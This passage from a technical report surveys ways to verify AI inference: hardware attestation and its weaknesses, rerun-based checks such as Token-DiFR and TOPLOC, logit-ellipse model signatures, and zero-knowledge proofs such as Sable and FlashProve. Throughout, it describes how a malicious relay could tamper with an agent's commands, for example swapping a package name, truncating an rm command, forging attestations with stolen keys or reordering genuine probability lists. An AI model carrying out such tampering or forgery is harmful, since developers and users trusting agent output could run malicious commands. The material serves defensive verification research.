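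TEE Anchor added only about 5 milliseconds to a check of an Intel machine, so speed is not an obstacle. Keeping the list of approved machines accurate is harder. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data centre could remove an approved machine from the building, and the machine would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or someone updated the list.

The developer also has to trust the organisation not to attack its own hardware, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary. Still, a named cloud company has contracts and a reputation to lose, unlike an anonymous operator.

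Cloud platforms differ in whether they prove that a virtual machine is running in their cloud. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in Azure, but Google's TDX machines had no equivalent. Anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce an attestation that appeared to come from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

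Only AWS can issue an attestation for a Nitro enclave, so a valid one also shows that the machine belongs to AWS. Nitro doesn't protect against an AWS insider with physical access, but it suits a relay such as OpenGradient's, because the relay's operator rents the machine and can't open it.

### Revoking keys and combining vendors

Manufacturers can revoke a stolen attestation key once they know about it. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that issued fake attestations with a genuine key, and Intel added the key to its revocation lists in November 2025. But a verifier that still uses a copy of the list saved before November 9 will accept the bot's attestations. The sample verifier that came with the bot used such an outdated copy.

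Intel knew which key to revoke because the researchers had reported their attack. If a thief uses a stolen key quietly, the key may never be added to the revocation list. With DDRop, no key leaves the processor, so the manufacturer would have to identify the machine rather than a leaked key. Under TEE Anchor, the organisation that vouches for a machine can withdraw its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

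Requiring hardware from two vendors adds less security than it seems to. TEE.fail and DDRop both affected Intel and AMD hardware, so an operator who could attack one vendor's hardware might well be able to attack the other's. Attested inference already combines signatures from Intel and Nvidia, but forging Intel's was enough to defeat both. A second signature helps only if something reliable proves that both came from the same machine.

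Running the same task on machines owned by several independent operators is better for integrity, since one honest operator is enough to expose a different result, but worse for secrecy, since every operator receives the data. Honest machines running the same language model may also produce different outputs, just as honest notaries can disagree.

### Large clouds and anonymous hosts

| Attack | Who could carry it out in a large cloud | Who could carry it out on an anonymous host |
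|---|---|---|
| Memory-bus attack | An insider, or someone who tampers with the hardware before delivery | The owner, at any time |
| Software-only attack | Someone who controls the cloud company's hypervisor | The owner, without opening the case |
| Impersonation with a stolen key | Anyone who has such a key, if the verifier doesn't check the machine's location | The same |

A relay operator who rents a virtual machine from a large cloud normally has no physical access to the server and does not control its hypervisor. To carry out the attacks in the first two rows, the operator would therefore need help from inside the cloud company or a serious breach of its security. Attestation still gives a developer meaningful protection from this operator.

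An operator who owns the server can carry out either kind of attack alone. A valid TDX or SEV-SNP attestation from such an operator mainly means that cheating would have taken some expertise and perhaps a few hundred dollars. Blockchain networks that had relied on these machines reached a similar conclusion after WireTap and TEE.fail. None of those that published a response said it would keep admitting anyone on a valid attestation alone.

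The last row of the table affects honest services too. Suppose a reputable company runs an attested relay in a large cloud, and nobody tampers with its hardware. Someone with a key stolen from another machine could copy the relay's measurement and run a server elsewhere that looks to customers like the same audited service. A verifier that checks only the measurement and Intel's signature would accept it.

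## Proving that the named model did the computation

A provider's signature is valid even if the answer came from a smaller model than the one named. Enclave evidence about the weights is reliable only if the hardware is secure, and a model trained to imitate another can pass statistical tests. Stronger evidence has to come from the computation itself.

### Rerunning the model

Anyone with the same weights can check an answer by running the model again and comparing the results. This takes less work than generating the answer, because the model writes one token at a time, while a verifier can feed it the finished answer in one go and see which token it would have chosen at each position. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put checking at three to five times faster than generating. The saving would be smaller for a coding agent, because the verifier has to process the whole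 conversation to check one short command.

The obvious test is whether the two answers match exactly, but honest reruns often fail it. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 8 is large enough to round up

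A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together. The order affects rounding, so a customer's answer can depend on other customers' traffic. The differences are tiny, but if two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one the model picks, and the text can diverge from there. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers.

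Deterministic kernels (low-level GPU programs) can prevent this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A verifier can then rerun the model once and require an exact match, but only if it uses the same model, serving software and type of GPU as the provider. A customer comparing several hosts usually can't arrange that.

### Allowing for rounding differences

Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, tolerates small differences. It relies on how most serving software randomly chooses tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so if the provider and the verifier agree on a seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token.

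Suppose the model has just written `pip install` and the verifier calculates these totals:

| Next token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pyyaml` | 8.0 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| `ruamel` | 7.1 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| `bad` | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The verifier expects `pyyaml`. Rounding could explain the gap of 0.1 if the answer contains `ruamel` instead, but not the gap of 6.8 if it contains `bad`. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with what honest servers produce.

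The researchers tested this method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of an honest server's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. After about 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest servers from ones that had rounded the weights to four bits to save memory. Subtler shortcuts took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when a server compressed only its stored intermediate results.

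The test was weaker when honest servers used different GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could not reliably detect a small change in temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, while keeping false alarms to 1%. One honest program for running that model also differed from the others about as much as a server that had taken a shortcut, so someone has to decide whether that program still serves the named model.

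The verifier needs fewer tokens if the provider also sends evidence from inside the model. For each token, a model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. TOPLOC records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper as Token-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix to summarise them in a few numbers. With either method, the verifier reruns the model and checks that its own activations give nearly the same results.

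| Method | Extra data per token | Tokens needed to detect four-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | None | About 300 |
| Activation-DiFR | Under 1 byte in easy cases, 7.25 bytes in the hardest test | 2 to 4 |
| TOPLOC | 32 bytes to do as well in the hardest test | A few |

The hardest test involved compressed intermediate results and different GPUs, not four-bit weights. Even at 32 bytes per token, a 500-token answer needs only 16 KB of storage.

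Activation checks have a serious weakness for an agent behind a relay, because they show that the model's activations fit the text but not that the model chose it. A relay with the weights could change `pyyaml` to `bad-yaml`, run the model over the altered answer and attach the matching activations. Token-DiFR does check the choice of tokens, but its usual score is an average, so one altered package name among hundreds of unaltered tokens could go unnoticed. A verifier looking for a relay's edits should also examine the largest gaps for individual tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that emphasising rare large gaps helped to detect occasional faults, although they didn't test altered commands.

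These checks are most useful for auditing hosts of open-weight models. Customers can run them without the host's help if they set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness and the need for a shared seed. The faults that the checks find may be accidental. In one comparison of companies hosting the Kimi K2 model, some hosts' tool-calling behaviour was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version's.

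### Checking part of the calculation

A client without the weights can still check a small part of the model's computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider publishes a hash that fixes the weights. For each answer, it sends another hash that fixes every intermediate value. It then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network, and the client recalculates the values on that path.

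The hashing took 5.8 milliseconds. The evidence for one check was about 3.4 MB, and the client checked it in 12.44 milliseconds. However, the client learns nothing directly about calculations off the path. The provider also has to reveal some of its weights, which a company with a secret model is unlikely to accept.

### The ellipse in a model's output

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) showed that the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens can identify the model, even if the provider has not signed the output.

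Near the end of its calculation, almost every modern language model scales a vector to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere. The model then multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get the scores for the next token. This multiplication stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse. Each model has its own ellipse because each has its own final weights.

Here is a version with two numbers instead of thousands. The scaled point is (0.6, 0.8), which is at distance 1 from the centre because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Model A stretches the first number by 3 and the second by 2, so its output is (1.8, 1.6). To check the output, a verifier reverses the stretching:

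(1.8 / 3)² + (1.6 / 2)² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1

Model B stretches the same point by 2 and 4 and produces (1.2, 3.2). The check for model A then gives 0.16 + 2.56 = 2.72 instead of 1, so the output didn't come from model A.

Finlayson and colleagues tried this on outputs from four open-weight models. The correct ellipse was always the closest, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it.

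To fake an output, a forger would need to know the ellipse. The known methods for finding it involve collecting outputs and fitting an ellipse to them. If the model's internal list has d numbers, fitting requires about d(d + 3)/2 outputs, or 8.4 million for d = 4,096. At September 2025 prices, collecting enough outputs would have cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The fitting calculation is an even bigger obstacle because its running time grows with d⁶, so doubling d makes it 64 times as long. The researchers extrapolated that the calculation would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, but caution that this is only a rough guide. Nobody has proved that a faster method doesn't exist.

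### Using the ellipse as a shared key

Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipse like the secret key of a message authentication code:

1. The provider gives the details of its ellipse to a trusted third party.
2. The provider returns the probabilities along with each answer.
3. If a dispute arises, the customer gives the probabilities to the third party.
4. The third party checks whether they lie on the ellipse.

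A developer can't do the last step alone, because anyone who knows the ellipse can also make forgeries. For the same reason, the method is useless for open-weight models, whose ellipses anyone can calculate from the published weights.

Checking for the ellipse also requires far more output than most APIs provide. The chosen token doesn't reveal the ellipse, so the verifier needs probabilities for thousands of other tokens the model could have chosen. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and four bytes per value, the full list would take up about 513 KB for every token written. In late 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered access to these probabilities, and customers could get enough of them only through workarounds on a few models.

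Even with that access, the ellipse wouldn't stop a relay from rearranging genuine lists of probabilities. Each list passes the check on its own, so the relay could save thousands of them and order them so that the most likely tokens spell out a new command. The provider could help the verifier detect this by keeping a database of every output. The verifier could also use a model to reconstruct the earlier text from the probabilities, which contain a lot of information about it. Both methods are much more complicated than signing the command.

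### How a proof of computation works

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer, and the client doesn't have to rerun the model or have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

The provider begins by publishing a commitment to the weights, such as a hash, so that it can't change them later. It then has to express the model as simple arithmetic on whole numbers. One small unit of a network might become these constraints:

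```
a = w1 * x1        // 2 * 3 = 6
b = w2 * x2        // -1 * 4 = -4
s = a + b          // 2
y = table[s]       // looks up the next value in a fixed list
```

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that running Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion values that the proof must cover. The provider commits to these values and has to show that they satisfy every constraint.

The client can check a long calculation quickly by choosing something random to test. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C:

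| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

(Each cell contains one row of the table.) The client picks the random numbers 1 and 3. It multiplies B by them and gets 23 and 31, then multiplies A by those and gets 85 and 193. Multiplying C by 1 and 3 also gives 85 and 193, so C passes. If the provider had changed the 50 in C to 51, the last number would have been 196 and C would have failed. For large tables, this check takes far less work than multiplying A by B again, and a false C is very unlikely to pass if the provider doesn't know the random numbers in advance.

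Sable uses the sumcheck protocol, a more elaborate method based on the same idea. The random numbers come from hashing the provider's commitments, so the client doesn't have to be online. By Solberg's analysis, the chance of a false proof passing is about 1 in 10³¹.

These systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so a provider could cheat. If the prime were 23, 5 × 6 would leave 7, and the provider could pass off 7 as the real product. Sable prevents this by limiting the size of every value so that calculations can't wrap around.

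Converting a model to whole numbers also changes it slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two newer Qwen models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A provider has to serve the converted model, because a proof about it doesn't cover answers from the original.

### The largest models proved so far

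Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype with open source code, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as protection against routing services that substitute cheaper models and attackers who tamper with a model's output. The published tests used Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that is much larger than those in earlier work. Solberg compares FlashProve with Sable, which appeared the same month:

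| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Text covered by one proof | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds for one proof |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Output checked by default | One token | The whole reply |

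Checking a Sable proof of this size takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable can also prove 16,384 tokens, which takes 398 seconds.

FlashProve's default setting checks only the token that follows the 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but doesn't require each one to be the model's first choice. FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one, so a relay could cut `rm -r build/tmp` to `rm -r build`. Sable's proof covers where the model stopped, so the shorter command would fail verification.

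Both systems still add a lot of overhead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own version of the model, and a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents.

Sable is a large improvement on older systems. zkLLM, published in 2024, took 986 seconds to prepare commitments and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way, one token at a time, would take about 18 days. Sable proves the whole text at once. After adjusting for model size and token count, Solberg found it 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

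Proving a small model's computation no longer requires a GPU. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) did it for a model with 0.27 billion parameters at 57.1 tokens per minute on an ordinary processor. The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The early version of its system handles up to 16,000 tokens.

### How long an agent would wait

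In Luo and colleagues' tests, the median model response took about 18 seconds. A Sable proof of a 4,096-token request would add about two minutes: 92.5 seconds to create, 11 seconds to download at 100 Mbit/s and 19 seconds to check. In a 50-call session, the agent would spend about 1.7 hours waiting for proofs.

FlashProve's proofs are much smaller, but batching makes each customer wait. At 111 tokens per second, a batch of 24 requests takes about 221 seconds.

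Proofs for real coding sessions would take far longer, because conversations can reach 100,000 tokens, about six times the longest text that Solberg proved. At 16,384 tokens, roughly half of Sable's work grew in proportion to the text's length, and the other half grew with the square of the length. If that pattern continued and the computer had enough memory, one proof at 100,000 tokens would take about 2.4 hours.

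Some systems save time by proving less or by dividing the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) first commits to the whole calculation, then proves only a sample of the model's layers. Its largest test was a single run of Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers. If a provider falsified one layer, a verifier checking eight at random would have a 10% chance of catching it. A provider that ran a different model would be easier to catch, because nearly every layer would be wrong. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so several machines can work in parallel, but its reported proof size of 6.9 KB per layer comes from small models.

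An agent could also run its commands immediately and ask for a proof later. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes one proof for an agent's whole transcript, including the results of tools that the provider runs. Such a proof would give an auditor strong evidence of which model the provider used, but it couldn't undo a harmful command that the agent had already run.

### Models with secret weights

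Most of the methods in this section are unavailable to someone who uses a secret model such as Claude or GPT:

| Method | Could a customer use it with a secret model? |
|---|---|
| Rerunning the model | No, unless the provider lets an auditor run it |
| Recalculating a path through the network | Only if the provider reveals some of its weights |
| Ellipse check | Through a third party, if the API returns enough probabilities |
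| Sable | Not safely, because each proof reveals a little about the weights |
| FlashProve | Yes, if the provider adopts it |

Solberg estimates that Sable would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, a number a busy provider would reach quickly. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but each commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, the provider would have to make a new commitment after about 16.5 million requests.

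Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof shows only that the answer came from the model the provider committed to. It doesn't show that this is the named model, because the provider could have committed to a small model under a large model's name from the start. An attested hash of secret weights has the same limitation.

### Tying the proof to the command that arrives

A proof of computation protects against a relay only if the client checks it against the request it sent and the answer it received. If a relay changed the package name in a command and forwarded the original proof, that proof would still be valid for the original answer.

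The client therefore has to supply the commitment to the model it expects, the request it sent, the random seed it agreed to and the answer it received itself when it checks the proof. The check then fails if the answer contains the altered package name. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system intended for commercial APIs, tested this kind of substitution, and its verifier rejected a proof presented with a different response.

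The request matters for the same reason as in signing. The seed prevents a relay from collecting several proved answers and choosing among them. Sable derives the seed from a random value that the client chooses.

An agent can't easily compare the proof with its own messages, because the proof covers the tokens that enter and leave the model, while the agent sends and receives JSON. The provider's software converts the conversation and tool descriptions into one long text, sometimes adding hidden instructions, and converts the model's output back into tool calls. The client has to repeat both conversions exactly, so the provider would need to publish the conversion rules and any text it adds. Without them, the client could confirm that the right model had written something, but not that it had written the command the agent is about to run.
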